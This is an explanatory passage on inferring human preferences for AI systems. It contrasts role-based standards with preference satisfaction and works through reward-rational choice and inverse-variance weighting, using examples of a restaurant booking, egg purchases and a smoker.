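Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the assumption behind most of these proposals, that an AI system should aim to satisfy preferences once someone has found the right ones. They argue that a system with a particular job should follow the standards appropriate to that job, and a general assistant should follow the ideal of a good assistant. For example, a good accountant doesn't help a client hide income, even if the client sincerely and consistently wants that help.

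They point out that RLHF already works partly in this way. Annotators who compare two responses are usually judging which one better meets a standard such as harmlessness, not which one they would enjoy more. The system learns the standard from their verdicts, which can be wrong about it. On this view, an annotator who reads "helpful" as "informative" has misunderstood the job, which is a different problem from having unusual tastes.

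Li also explains why pooling everyone's answers can fail. In a hospital, for example, nurses may have learned to concentrate on the patient's care as a whole and doctors on accurate diagnosis. Both follow the same broad principles of medical ethics, but an AI system trained on their combined preferences may not meet the standards of either profession. Li suggests building systems for particular settings and accepting that they won't suit others.

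Someone still has to find out what the standards are, and people disagree about them. If a smoker who wants to quit asks an assistant for cigarettes, one person might expect a good assistant to place the order without comment, and another might expect it to remind the smoker about wanting to quit. Developers would need surveys and interviews to discover these expectations, and a majority could still endorse a standard that treats some users badly. Li adds that consulting the affected groups gives them the work of explaining their values, and that some groups have fewer means to do it.

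A role can also make the user's preferences matter. A good assistant usually books the holiday its user wants, not the one it thinks best. Standards are most useful for deciding what an assistant should refuse, what it should mention and when it should ask. Within those limits, it still has to infer the user's wishes from what they have said and done.

### Treating every signal as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a way to put different kinds of evidence into one calculation. They treat each thing a person does as a choice that gives evidence of a single reward function. Demonstrating a task, comparing two options, pushing a robot away and switching it off all count as choices. The model extends the random utility formula from two options to any number:

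P(choosing an option) = exp(β × its reward) / the sum of exp(β × reward) over all the options

How reliably a person picks the better option, represented by β, can differ between kinds of evidence. The system also has to make an assumption about what else the person could have done. For instance, a user's silence about a restaurant booking is a sign of approval only if the user saw the booking and had a chance to cancel it.

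Suppose an assistant thinks it equally likely that Uma cares about having a quiet restaurant and that she cares only about price. It then receives a statement, a choice and a correction, and the model gives these chances for each:

| What Uma does | Chance if she cares about quiet | Chance if she cares only about price | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for somewhere quiet | 80% | 20% | 4 |
| Picks the quieter and dearer of two restaurants | 75% | 25% | 3 |
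| Cancels a booking at a noisy one | 60% | 20% | 3 |

Multiplying the ratios gives odds of 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 to 1, or a 97% probability that Uma cares about quiet. But multiplying is correct only if the three signals have independent errors. If she did all three on one evening because she had a headache, they are closer to a single piece of evidence, and the request alone would give a probability of only 80%.

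### Averaging two estimates

When the evidence comes as numbers, the usual method is to weight each estimate by the inverse of its variance. Suppose a researcher wants to know how much importance Viktor gives to animal welfare when he buys food, on a scale from 0 to 1. A survey gives 0.8 with a variance of 0.04, and his purchases give 0.5 with a variance of 0.01. The weights are 1 / 0.04 = 25 and 1 / 0.01 = 100, so the combined estimate is:

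(25 × 0.8 + 100 × 0.5) / (25 + 100) = 70 / 125 = 0.56

The variance of this estimate is 1 / 125 = 0.008, lower than that of either source. If both sources measure the same thing and their errors are independent and average zero, no other weighted average of the two is more precise. Chance could easily produce the gap of 0.3 between them, because their difference has a standard deviation of √(0.04 + 0.01), or about 0.22.

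If the researcher collects ten times as much of both kinds of evidence and gets the same two averages, the variances fall to 0.004 and 0.001. The gap between the averages is now more than four standard deviations, far too large to be chance. The combined estimate is still 0.56, but its 95% interval has narrowed to between 0.505 and about 0.62. That interval excludes both averages, so the formula now gives a precise estimate that neither the survey nor the purchases support.

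This happens because the formula allows only for random error. Viktor may care at a level of 0.8 but shop where the higher-welfare eggs have usually sold out. Each further purchase would then move the estimate towards 0.5 and away from the true value. Or he may have exaggerated in the survey to make a good impression, and his purchases may show more accurately how much he cares.

A researcher can allow for such systematic errors by adding a variance for them. The table uses the original amount of evidence. Where there is a systematic error, its assumed standard deviation is 0.3, which adds 0.09 to the variance.

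| Which source may have a systematic error | Weight of survey | Weight of purchases | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 25 | 100 | 0.56 |
| Survey | 7.7 | 100 | 0.52 |
| Purchases | 25 | 10 | 0.71 |
| Both | 7.7 | 10 | 0.63 |

The evidence is the same in every row, so the assumptions about error account for all the differences. A researcher can't tell from the two averages which row is right, for much the same reason that behaviour alone can't separate what people want from how they choose. Other evidence can help. If Viktor looks at his receipts and says he would have bought the other eggs had they been in stock, the researcher can check the shop's records. If they bear him out, that supports the third row better than his answer to whether he really cares about animals.

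Averaging the survey and the purchases does not help, whatever the weights, if they measure different things. Suppose a smoker says they want to smoke no cigarettes but buys 20 a day. With the original weights of 25 and 100, the average is 16 a day. An assistant that ordered 16 would be following neither the smoker's habit nor their goal. It would do better to keep separate estimates of what the smoker is likely to buy tonight and what they want to be doing in a year, and to ask which should guide the order.
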